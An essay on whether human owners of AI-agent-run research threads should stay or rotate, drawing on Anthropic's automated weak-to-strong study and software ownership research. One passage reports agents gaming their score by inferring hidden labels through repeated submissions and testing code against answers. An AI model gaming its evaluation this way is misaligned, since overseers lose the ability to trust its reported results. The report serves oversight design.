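# Rotating human ownership of AI-driven research threads

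## What it means to own research that AI carries out

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. It might write code, run it, read the output and decide what to try next. AI companies now use agents for a good deal of their own research, and much of that work consists of research threads, each a continuing series of experiments on one question. The owner of a thread is the named researcher who directs it, accepts or rejects its results and is accountable for them.

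An organisation with many threads has to decide how long each owner stays. It can leave one person in charge until the thread ends, replace that person on a schedule, or hand the thread to a team. Software teams, hospitals and audit firms have faced versions of this choice for decades. But in AI-run research the owner does little of the work by hand, so it is less clear what the owner knows that a successor would have to learn.

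### One thread from question to verdict

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an unusually full example in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

People chose the research question, which was how much of its own ability a strong model can still reach when it has to learn a task from a weaker model that is often wrong. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and they care about it because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account, attributes the choice to the problem's single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

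People also wrote the scoring rule. It is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on test questions kept out of training. The student is the strong model after learning from the weak one, and the ceiling is the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher scored 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR would be 0.5. To protect this number, the researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, moved the scoring to a remote server, and balanced the coding questions so that a question's difficulty would not reveal its answer.

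Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 owned the experiments. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, and all of them shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed small tests, trained models, read the results and chose what to do next. At this stage, the humans only gave each agent a vague starting direction of a few words, such as trying interpretability tools or thinking about reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a handful of similar ideas and made much less progress. But in development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents without one.

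Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 combined agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two scores are not fully comparable, because the people were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test set had in effect become a practice set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the lead is far too large for the seven days alone to explain, and the best method partly held up on material the agents had not practised on.

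Interpreting the results turned out to be a bigger job for the owner than the plan suggested. The agents analysed their own results competently, but they also gamed the score. On the mathematics questions, one agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right and skipped the weak teacher. On the coding questions, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Some agents worked out hidden labels by flipping one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this. They caught and disqualified the entries and patched the environment, but the agents then found new tricks.

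The researchers then tested whether the surviving ideas worked elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, where the gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the production result is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect that they set up the trial poorly, but they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

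Agents and people both decided whether to continue or stop, but at different scales. An agent could drop an idea after a bad early result, or find the fault in the training logs and try the idea again. People decided which ideas to test on new data, which one to try in production, and what the whole effort had established.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published two months later, says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played in the project. That seems to understate the human role, because without people to notice the cheating and arrange the transfer tests, the thread would have ended with high scores and no way to tell which ones to believe. The thread also had a clear numerical target. When researchers disagree about what would count as success, an owner has more to settle before any agent starts and more to judge when the results come in.

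### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026 with a snapshot of figures from inside the company, covers how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes. The first measure distinguishes AI that "collaborates" from AI that "leads". *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Anthropic treats a shift from collaborating to leading as a risk to watch for.

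The weak-to-strong agents are hard to place on that scale. They designed every experiment, which sounds like leading, but they did not make the two decisions that everything else depended on: which problem to work on and what would count as solving it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has no such category and mostly measures volume. It reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

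OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That is limited evidence that people still do the planning, because the output is measured in tokens, which are fragments of text. A program runs to thousands of tokens and a decision to abandon a project can fit in ten, so planning would be a small share whoever did it. The intervention rate is better evidence. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still choose research priorities, judge which findings deserve more work, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system.

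A similar split appears outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it.

The one outside check comes from METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to internal data. According to Globaia's summary, METR's best guess was that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The gain came mainly from AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders cannot fully retrace METR's reasoning because, as its *Independent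 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The owner's decisions still matter, though perhaps not for long in their present form. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The sample includes only moments when the person chose badly, so the results do not show that the models have better judgment overall. They do suggest that agents are beginning to take over the choice of next step as well.

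### Directing, understanding and answering for the work

A researcher who runs her own experiments directs the work, understands it and is accountable for it, and she seldom has reason to distinguish the three. When agents run the experiments, a person can do one of these without the others.

Directing means choosing the question, the scoring rule and the starting points, and deciding when to stop. Understanding means being able to explain why a result came out as it did, what else the agents tried, and what would make the result fail. Answering for the work means being the person colleagues go to when a result does not hold up, having the authority to withdraw it, and taking a share of the blame if it was wrong.

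People can easily direct work without understanding much of it. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. That engineer chose the task and presumably answers for it, but can hardly know the fixes as well as someone who had spent four years making them. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, some already feared losing the technical depth they need to supervise Claude.

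The weak-to-strong study is more reassuring. Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. They do not expect this to last if researchers reward agents for scores alone.

Separating these parts of ownership matters when a thread changes owner because they transfer at different speeds. An organisation can transfer direction in an afternoon by giving someone else the dashboard and the computing budget. It can name a new person to answer for the thread just as fast, although that leaves open who answers for last month's results. Understanding transfers only as quickly as the new owner can learn, and a person can follow only so many threads closely at once. If the old owner never understood the thread well, there may also be less to pass on than people assume.

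### Turns, rotation and handover

A turn is the period during which one person owns a thread or holds a duty. Rotation means replacing that person on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Replacing an owner who resigns, or whom a manager removes after a bad result, is not rotation. The handover is the transfer of the thread from one owner to the next, including notes, conversation and any overlap, which is a period when both owners work on the thread.

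A handover can include more when agents do the research. Human researchers mostly write up what worked, whereas agents, as Wen and colleagues point out, record every negative result and dead end by default. A new owner could therefore search the full history of a thread, including the ideas that looked promising and failed, though it is unclear whether anyone can absorb 800 hours of it.

People who want a lasting owner argue that knowledge of a thread builds up slowly and that a single name keeps responsibility clear. Those who favor scheduled changes argue that an owner grows attached to past decisions, and that a newcomer with no stake in them will see faults the owner missed or defended. Under team ownership, several people share the thread and take short turns on call, with one person at a time responding to whatever the running agents need.

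Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements on AI-run research. Some people have proposed rotating the overseers of AI agents, but no published trial appears to have rotated the owners of research threads and measured the effect on the results. The weak-to-strong study had a similar setting but doesn't help here, because it ran for five days and varied the agents' instructions, not the people in charge.

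Most of the evidence therefore has to come from software, operations, auditing, banking and medicine, and some of it applies better than the rest. A programmer who leaves a project takes away knowledge gained by writing the code. When the owner of an AI-run thread leaves, the code and the logs stay, and the same agents can carry on, so studies of departing programmers may overstate the loss. Auditing is a closer match in that an auditor, like a thread owner, judges work that someone else has done.

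## The case for one lasting owner

The simplest arrangement leaves one researcher in charge of a thread from the first experiment to the last. The first argument for it is that she remembers much of the reasoning she never wrote down. Agents log every experiment, including the failures, but the logs may not show why she distrusted a score that looked fine, or which idea she shelved because of a bug since fixed. In the weak-to-strong project, a researcher who had caught an agent working out the hidden labels would be quick to suspect the next sudden jump in the score. A successor could find the episode in the logs only if he knew to look for it.

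A lasting owner also sees the whole course of the thread, which can help catch research mistakes that are hard to spot in any single week. Someone adjusts the scoring rule a little, and someone else drops a control to save computing time. Each change is reasonable at the time, but an owner who saw them all can notice that the thread no longer addresses its original question.

A lasting owner also has more reason to test doubtful results promptly, because she expects to still be responsible for the thread months later. An owner whose turn ends in March can accept a doubtful result in February, report the high score and leave the transfer tests to the next owner. A lasting owner may grow attached to a failing idea, but an outside reviewer can challenge her without taking the thread away.

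For evidence, supporters can point to a long-standing convention in science and to studies of who writes software.

### The principal investigator

Research funders mostly assume a lasting owner. A grant names a principal investigator, who directs the project, answers to the funder for it, and normally stays until the grant ends. *Prior Approval Requirements*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, requires an institution to get permission before the investigator withdraws, is absent for three months or more in a row, or cuts the time spent on the project by at least 25% from the approved level. The University of Southern California's guidance, USC (2020), gives an example: going from 40% of one's working time to 30% requires permission, and several smaller cuts are added together.

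The rule dates back to at least 2004, since an archived NIH text from that year has the same thresholds and example. Other US funders have similar rules. CSU Pueblo's *Guidance for Change of Principal Investigator or Co-Principal Investigators*, which follows a general federal regulation on grants, requires approval even for an interim investigator who will step down when the original one returns.

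The owner of an AI-run thread has a role fairly similar to a principal investigator's. Many investigators run few experiments themselves. Students and junior researchers do the laboratory work and move on after a few years, so the investigator may be the only person who remembers the whole project.

But the convention is weak evidence that lasting owners do better research. The rules let a funder control who runs the work it pays for, and nobody based them on a comparison of projects that kept their leader with projects that changed leaders. The time scales are also very different, since the weak-to-strong agents needed only five days and a whole thread could begin and end within the three-month absence that triggers the NIH rule.

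### Strong, weak and collective ownership

Software teams have argued about ownership for longer, often using terms from the software author Martin Fowler's post *Code Ownership* (2006). Under strong ownership, each module (a self-contained part of a program) belongs to one developer, and colleagues who need a change must ask that developer to make it. Under weak ownership, each module still has an owner who is responsible for it, but other people may edit it. Collective ownership has no individual owners, according to InfoQ's *Meeting the Challenge of Collective Code Ownership*.

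Fowler thought the choice of code ownership should depend on local conditions, though many of his friends favoured collective ownership. In *Shifting To Code Ownership* (2006), he relayed an anonymous colleague's account of moving a team from collective to weak ownership because a couple of developers were programming carelessly. The team sped up, but the colleague had also given the developers some "rather candid feedback", so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from naming owners.

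None of these categories determines how long an owner stays. A strong owner could be replaced every quarter, and a weak one could stay for years. This matters because the studies below measure how concentrated the work on a piece of code was and mostly leave out how long its owner had been there.

### Windows Vista and Windows 7

The best-known study is *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), in which Bird, Nagappan and colleagues examined Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each binary, one of the thousands of compiled files that make up Windows, they counted the changes each developer had made since the previous release. They called developers with more than 5% of the changes major contributors and the others minor contributors. They defined ownership as the share of changes made by the most active developer. If Ana made 60 of 100 changes, Ben 37 and Carla 3, the binary had two major contributors,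 one minor contributor and an ownership of 60%. Other thresholds between 2% and 10% gave similar results.

The team then compared these counts with each binary's failures before and after release. Wilson (2011), in a review of the same title, reprints the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the binaries fall in the same order whether ranked by contributors or by failures, 0 would mean no relation, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

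| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Top contributor's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
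| Churn (amount of code changed) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The number of minor contributors correlated very strongly with failures, except for failures after the release of Windows 7. Those correlations were low for every measure because many binaries had no reported failures yet when the team ran the analysis.

Large and complex binaries have more contributors and also fail more often, so the team used regressions to control for size, complexity and other known influences. Binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures, before and after release, in both versions of Windows. The team also had a model that predicted failures from who had worked on what, and its predictions became much worse when they removed the minor contributions.

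These figures are better evidence that many small contributions go with failures than that a dominant owner prevents them. The top contributor's share correlates moderately with failures in Vista, less with failures before the release of Windows 7, and hardly at all with failures afterwards. The total number of contributors correlates with failures almost as strongly as the number of minor contributors does. Consistent with this, the team recommends that changes by minor contributors be reviewed more closely and that these contributors first talk to someone experienced with the binary. The team also recommends that testers give priority to components with low ownership.

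### Other products and other measures

In *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka repeated the work on four Microsoft products (Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows). Because a binary can contain hundreds of source files, each with its own owner, they looked at single files and at directories. Most files had only one or two contributors, so they raised the threshold for a major contributor from 5% to 50%.

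In all four products, files in which one person had made a larger share of the changes had fewer bugs, with correlations from −0.25 to −0.48. For directories, using the average share across their files, the correlations ranged from −0.46 to −0.68. Files without a strong owner had about six times as many bugs on average.

In interviews, six Office engineers said they did not mind several people working on a file when this was intentional, but they worried about files that they had not known were shared. Office encourages people to move around and discourages strong ownership, but an expert in the area approves each change. Some files also had no strong owner because one person or team was handing the code to another. A separate bug count for those files would have been the closest thing in this literature to a test of handovers, but Greiler and colleagues do not give one.

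Greiler and colleagues warn teams against simply enforcing strong ownership, since it stops knowledge from spreading. They cite earlier research showing that developers work hard to build mental models of their code and rarely write them down. Both sides can use that finding, because if the knowledge is unwritten, losing the owner harms the work, but so does having only one person who holds it.

The relation is weaker outside Microsoft. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc tested seven open-source Java systems in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014). Even in the most favourable setting, which covered packages (groups of files) over each project's whole history, the number of minor contributors had a correlation above 0.5 with faults in only three systems. Size was a better predictor of faults in six. When they controlled for size, no correlation for minor contributors exceeded 0.41, and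 two were not statistically significant.

They concluded that there is no general "ownership law". They suggested this is because a few "heroes" work on every part of an open-source project for years, while many other people fix one bug and leave, so quality depends mostly on the heroes. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), an earlier report by the Windows researchers, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, had found the strongest relation between ownership and quality in Vista, a weaker one in the programming tool Eclipse and the weakest in the browser Firefox.

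The comparison with Windows is a little unfair, though. Foucault and colleagues had data only on faults that appeared after release, and the Windows 7 correlations for those faults were weak too. They also kept the 5% threshold for single files, where it makes little sense because one change in a file with ten changes is already 10%. An AI company's threads probably resemble Microsoft's projects more than volunteer ones, since full-time staff direct them.

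In *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (2011), Rahman and Devanbu used a finer measure than the Windows team's count of changes. They traced code that later needed repair back to the people who had written it. According to Aranda (2011), who reviewed the paper, faulty code was more often the work of a single developer than of several, which seems to contradict the Windows results. But developers with more experience of the particular file introduced fewer defects, while general experience in the project made no difference. This finding supports a lasting owner better than anything in the Windows study, because it concerns a person's own history with the code.

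All these studies measured ownership by who wrote the code. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) also counted who reviewed it, across six releases of the open-source systems Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors had reviewed changes but written none. Of those who would be minor contributors by authorship alone, 13% to 58% had done more than 5% of the module's reviewing.

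Minor contributors differ in how much they review. Modules without defects after release tended to have more developers who wrote little but reviewed a lot. Defective modules had more developers who did little of either, and that pattern remained significant in five of the six releases after controlling for module size, churn and how widely changes were spread across files. The top author's share of the changes added no significant explanatory power to any model that included it.

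This study applies to AI-run research better than the other software studies do, because the owner of a thread writes almost nothing and spends her time reviewing what agents produced. It suggests that defects are less common where the people involved know the module, and that reviewing code is one way to get to know it. But the knowledge doesn't have to belong to one person, or to the same person throughout.

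### Many contributors at once or one owner after another

These results are all correlations. Difficult code may attract more contributors and also contain more bugs. Controls for size and complexity only partly account for difficulty, since a short file can hold a very hard problem. Bugs can also increase the number of contributors by bringing in outsiders to fix them. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out of their ownership measure and got similar results when they put them back, so this reverse causation probably explains little of the pattern at Microsoft.

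A bigger difficulty is that none of the studies compared a lasting owner with a series of owners. The same rotation can look harmless, harmful or ideal, depending on the threshold and the period counted. Suppose four researchers own a thread in turn, for three months each, and each makes 25% of the changes. All four are major contributors under the 5% threshold, but under the 50% threshold they are all minor contributors and the thread has no strong owner. If only the last three months are counted, one person made all the changes, which is the strongest ownership possible.

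The Windows counts began at the previous release, so a developer who took over a binary on the first day of the Windows 7 cycle would look the same as one who had worked on it for ten years. The number of major contributors is the closest figure to a count of successive owners, but it has no consistent relation to quality. Having more major contributors was associated with more failures in Vista and fewer in Windows 7.

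Foucault and colleagues found that the period studied can reverse the link between ownership and faults. In Equinox, a part of Eclipse, packages with a more dominant top contributor had more faults when the researchers counted changes since the last release (a correlation of 0.60) but fewer when they counted the whole history (−0.49). One possible reason is that packages nobody had touched recently scored zero on ownership and also had few faults.

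The software evidence therefore supports a narrower rule than lasting ownership. Few people should make occasional changes to a thread, and someone who knows it well should review those changes. A rotation with one owner at a time can fully satisfy the first part. The second is harder to satisfy because each new owner starts with little experience of the thread, and Rahman and Devanbu's results suggest that the experience that matters is with the particular code.

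### When agents write the code

Counts of authorship lose much of their meaning when agents do the writing. If the nine agents in the weak-to-strong project had contributed equally, a count would credit each with about 11% of the work, enough to make it a major contributor, and credit the researchers with none. Replacing every human on the project would leave these figures unchanged. With some tools, a count would make the opposite error and credit the developer with work she may never have read. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), OpenAI's Codex submits code under the developer's own login, and fewer than 2% of its submissions carry any marker showing that Codex was involved.

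The same study followed 6,774 agent-written changes that popular open-source projects had accepted, to see who later fixed them. Among changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 4.5% needed a fix that the researchers could verify. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the change and 27.4% came from people.

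"The same agent" here means the same product, such as Codex or Devin, and a new session may remember nothing of the old one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that when a developer in a human team abandons code, an experienced colleague often takes ownership of it, but there is no such colleague when an agent writes and repairs its own code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that review and approval rely on people being able to question the author later, which they can't do once an agent's session has ended.

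AI-driven research adds an argument for a lasting owner that did not apply to ordinary software. If the agents start afresh and the owner's colleagues never worked on the code, the owner may be the only one who remembers how the thread developed.

People may learn more about agent-written code than the repair figures suggest. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 agent-written files for at least six months and found that people made 83% of the later changes. They counted all maintenance, of which only 12% was bug fixes, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes within 30 days. Sawada and colleagues also identified agents by account name, so work that an agent did under a person's login would count as human. Both studies cover code that agents first wrote between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents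 have improved a great deal since then, so the human share of maintenance has probably fallen.

A lasting owner also has to treat the work as her own, and two studies of students give some reason to doubt that she will. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who programmed with ChatGPT considered an average of 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), 33 students had agents write both the specification and the code. The median student read 30% of the code before accepting it. Seventeen of the 33 felt responsible for its defects, but six of those could not have changed the code without the agent.

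Students who read more of the code felt that they owned more of it (correlation 0.43), although it is unclear from the survey whether the reading caused the feeling or the reverse. One student, with 100,000 lines of code and a deadline, skipped much of the review and felt that "the project was slipping out of my control."

A senior researcher has more skill and more at stake than a student with a deadline, and her main job is to judge results, using the code as one part of the evidence. But the argument for keeping her as owner depends on her learning as the thread goes on. If she accepts most of the agents' work unread, little knowledge will be lost when someone replaces her, however long she stayed.

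## The case for changing the owner on a schedule

An owner who doesn't read most of the agents' work may learn little by staying, but she can still get used to how the thread works. She picked the scoring rule months ago, has reported results that depend on it, and no longer thinks of it as a choice. Supporters of rotation would give the thread to someone else on a date set in advance.

Supporters give three reasons for rotating owners. First, a newcomer is more likely to notice or admit a fault, which is known as the fresh-eyes effect. A newcomer to the weak-to-strong project, for example, might have asked why agents could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server. Second, supporters argue that an owner who expects a successor will keep a more honest record, because a colleague will soon build on her results and find out which ones hold. Third, each change of owner adds someone who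 knows the thread, so a resignation does less damage.

The fixed date matters because a handover that happens only after something goes wrong looks like a punishment, which gives owners a reason to hide trouble. Without one, managers would also have to rely on reports from the owner, who may be the last person to see a problem.

The argument that rotation keeps records honest is open to question, since an owner who is about to leave can also hand over a doubtful result without testing it. The best tests of whether rotation makes reporting more honest and helps new owners see problems that the previous owner missed come from banking and auditing. Software researchers have mostly studied how rotation spreads knowledge.

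### Rotating the overseers of agents

The nearest published proposal concerns people who oversee agents, whether or not they own the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight needs. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation. As a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, so they are poorly prepared to step in when the system fails.

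Agents add to the problem because they produce plans, actions and results faster than anyone can read them. People who approve one step after another stop paying close attention. If developers train new agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotations and shifts, among many other remedies. In rotations, people move between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. This should prevent fatigue and "cognitive surrender", which roughly means accepting an AI's answers without thinking them through. In shifts, several people share the oversight of a long or high-stakes task so that each can rest. Organisations could also plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output. An overseer who misses one could then take a break, rotate or retrain.

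The best argument for a schedule is that it does not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. A tired overseer is bad at noticing that she is tired, but with a fixed date the thread changes owner whether or not she notices.

Still, the proposal only partly supports changing owners. Mitchell and colleagues would count it as a rotation if an owner did a week of analysis without AI and then returned to the same thread. If two owners swap threads after a year of overseeing agents, each sees new material, but neither has rested or recovered any lost skill. Moving someone because they missed a planted error is a response to a failure, so it has the drawbacks that a schedule avoids.

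Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test rotation. To support rotations, they cite, among other work, a study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles, and for shifts they cite US rules on airline crews' duty hours. These sources are mainly about how long someone can stay alert, so they don't settle whether an owner should give up a thread after six months.

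### Counting who knows what

Software teams use the truck factor to measure how badly departures would hurt a project. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave the project without anyone who knows most of it. The name comes from a grim joke about how many developers a truck would have to hit. People worried about this before the term existed. In 1994, a member of Python's mailing list reported that people at a meeting had objected to using the language because it depended so heavily on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

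Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate the number from a project's history of changes. They start by giving each developer a "degree of authorship" (DOA) for each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number made by everyone else. Creating a file counts for almost as much as making seven later changes to it. Other people's changes lower the score, but each one lowers it by less than the one before because of the logarithm.

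A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. A file can have several authors. Avelino and colleagues took the formula's weights from earlier research and set the two thresholds after inspecting 120 files by hand.

The algorithm then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, until more than half the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

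Across 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and another 31% had a truck factor of 2. The Linux operating system kernel had the highest, at 57. But the result can depend heavily on which files the researchers count. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, scored 250 when they included the thousands of installation recipes contributed by users, and 2 when they didn't. An AI company would have the same difficulty deciding whether a side experiment counts as its own thread.

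Avelino and colleagues also asked the projects' developers whether the results were right, and used the answers from 62 projects. In 84% of the clear answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Most of those who disagreed thought someone else could take over, and two projects had already survived the loss of their main author. But PocketHub, an Android app that GitHub had once maintained, became almost inactive after its single main author left.

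The developers named documentation far more often than any other protection against a sudden departure. The agents' logs should therefore protect an AI-run thread fairly well, though a second person who knows the owner's unwritten reasons would still be useful.

### One rotation with three researchers

Suppose three researchers own the threads they started: Dana has threads 1 and 2, Eli has thread 3, and Farah has thread 4. Each thread counts as a file, and each decision an owner records counts as a change to it. Each thread's owner has made 20 changes to it.

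At this point every thread has one author. If Dana leaves, half the threads still have an author, so the algorithm continues. If Eli leaves too, only a quarter do, so the algorithm stops and gives a truck factor of 2.

Now every thread changes owner once, and each new owner makes 20 changes. On each thread, the first owner scores 6.69 and the new owner scores 5.60, or 84% as much, so both count as authors.

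| Thread | Authors before the rotation | Authors after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana | Dana, Eli |
| 2 | Dana | Dana, Farah |
| 3 | Eli | Eli, Dana |
| 4 | Farah | Farah, Dana |

After the rotation, all four threads still have an author if Dana leaves, and half do if Eli leaves as well. Coverage falls below half only when Farah goes too, so the truck factor has risen to 3, the whole team. The practical gain is larger than that suggests, because no single resignation now leaves any thread without an author, whereas Dana's would previously have left two threads with nobody who knew them.

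But turns that are too short or too long can eliminate the gain. If each new owner makes only 10 changes, the new owner's score is 57% of the first owner's, so the new owners do not count as authors and the truck factor stays at 2. If each makes 40 changes, the first owners' scores fall to 73% of the new owners', so the first owners no longer count as authors. The truck factor then returns to 2 because the knowledge has moved to the new owners instead of being shared. In this example, both owners count only if the new one makes between 17 and 38 changes.

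Those exact numbers mean little for research, since the weights come from studies of source code. But the pattern is plausible, because a new owner learns little in a short turn and the previous owner may forget the work during a long one.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) uses a newer formula, in which a developer's score for a file falls with the number of days since they last changed it. After 90 days without changing the file, the developer loses more than twice as many points as they earned by creating it. If researchers forget threads at anything like that rate, a former owner is a useful backup for months rather than years.

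### Job rotation in software companies

Software companies have long moved people between projects. *Benefits and limitations of project-to-project job rotation in software organizations* (Santos, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) combines a review of 17 earlier studies, only one of which had job rotation as its main subject, with interviews of 28 people on four projects at a Brazilian software company with just over 500 employees.

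Eight of the 19 effects found were benefits. People exchanged more knowledge, learned more, communicated better and were more motivated. They had more varied tasks, used a wider range of skills and found the work less monotonous, and managers could staff teams more flexibly.

Nine effects were drawbacks. Moves were hard to plan and took time. The person who moved had to pass on knowledge to the old project while learning the new one, so workload and mental effort went up, and productivity dropped for a while. Some teams resented the newcomer. People who moved frequently waited longer for useful feedback, because no manager had seen enough of their work, and they disliked leaving work unfinished.

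The remaining two effects, on friendships and on specialisation, were good for some people and bad for others. Some engineers were glad not to become specialists, but another complained that "you never get to fully know or understand anything". One interviewee thought a person who moved to a new project would have to study hard for a month or two just to start understanding it.

These findings apply only loosely to rotating thread owners. The company didn't move people on a schedule. It moved them when a project needed staff or skills, when someone fitted badly, or when an employee asked to move. Many of those who moved were engineers with no overall responsibility for the project. The evidence for knowledge exchange, the benefit that matters most here, also comes from what people reported. Nobody checked whether projects with more rotation coped better when someone left.

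A later survey of 126 professionals at 40 companies in Brazil was less favourable to rotation (Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019, *Work Design and Job Rotation in Software Engineering*). Those who more often changed projects or teams reported more burnout, lower satisfaction, less complex work and less sense of doing a whole piece of work. The paper gives the direction of these correlations but not their size.

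The survey results are hard to reconcile with the interviews, which had linked rotation to higher motivation. The researchers suggest that people praise rotation in interviews because they like the idea of variety, even when rotation has not made their own work more varied. Another possibility is that companies move people who are already unhappy, since a bad fit is a common reason for a move. Either way, the survey does not support the hope that rotation prevents fatigue, although it covered changes of project or team, while Mitchell and colleagues were thinking of switches between tasks.

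The interviews and the survey agree on only one effect, that moving can leave people feeling they are not doing a complete piece of work. Researchers may well mind this more than engineers do, because their credit usually comes from a thread's verdict. An organisation could reduce the problem by scheduling changes of owner between series of experiments.

### Spreading knowledge through review

If the aim is only for more people to know each thread, an organisation can keep its owners and choose reviewers more carefully. Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, tested this idea on the review histories of large software projects. They simulated replacing reviewers with the people that different selection rules would have chosen, then counted the files at risk, meaning those known to one current developer or none.

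Picking reviewers who already owned the files concentrated knowledge in a small core group and raised the risk from departures by up to 65%. Picking reviewers who would learn from the review and were likely to stay cut the number of files at risk by 29%, but it also cut the reviewers' expertise by 26%, which Mirsaeedi and Rigby considered unacceptable.

The proposed tool, Sophia, recommends an expert when several people already know the files and a learner when too few do. In the simulations, this cut the number of files at risk by 28% and raised expertise by 6%, while the core team's workload grew by less than 0.1%.

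Another option is to add a reviewer instead of replacing one. In the simulations of *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer*, adding a reviewer to every change that involved poorly known files, 16.6% of all proposed changes, cut the risk from departures by 82%. A more selective rule added a reviewer to only 1.9% of changes and still cut the number of files at risk by 42%. Most of the risk is evidently in a small part of the code. A similar rule for research would add reviewers first to threads that only the owner knows.

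In the example with four threads, Eli could review thread 1, Farah thread 2, and Dana threads 3 and 4. Each thread would then have two people who know it, as it did after the rotation, and nobody would have to hand anything over.

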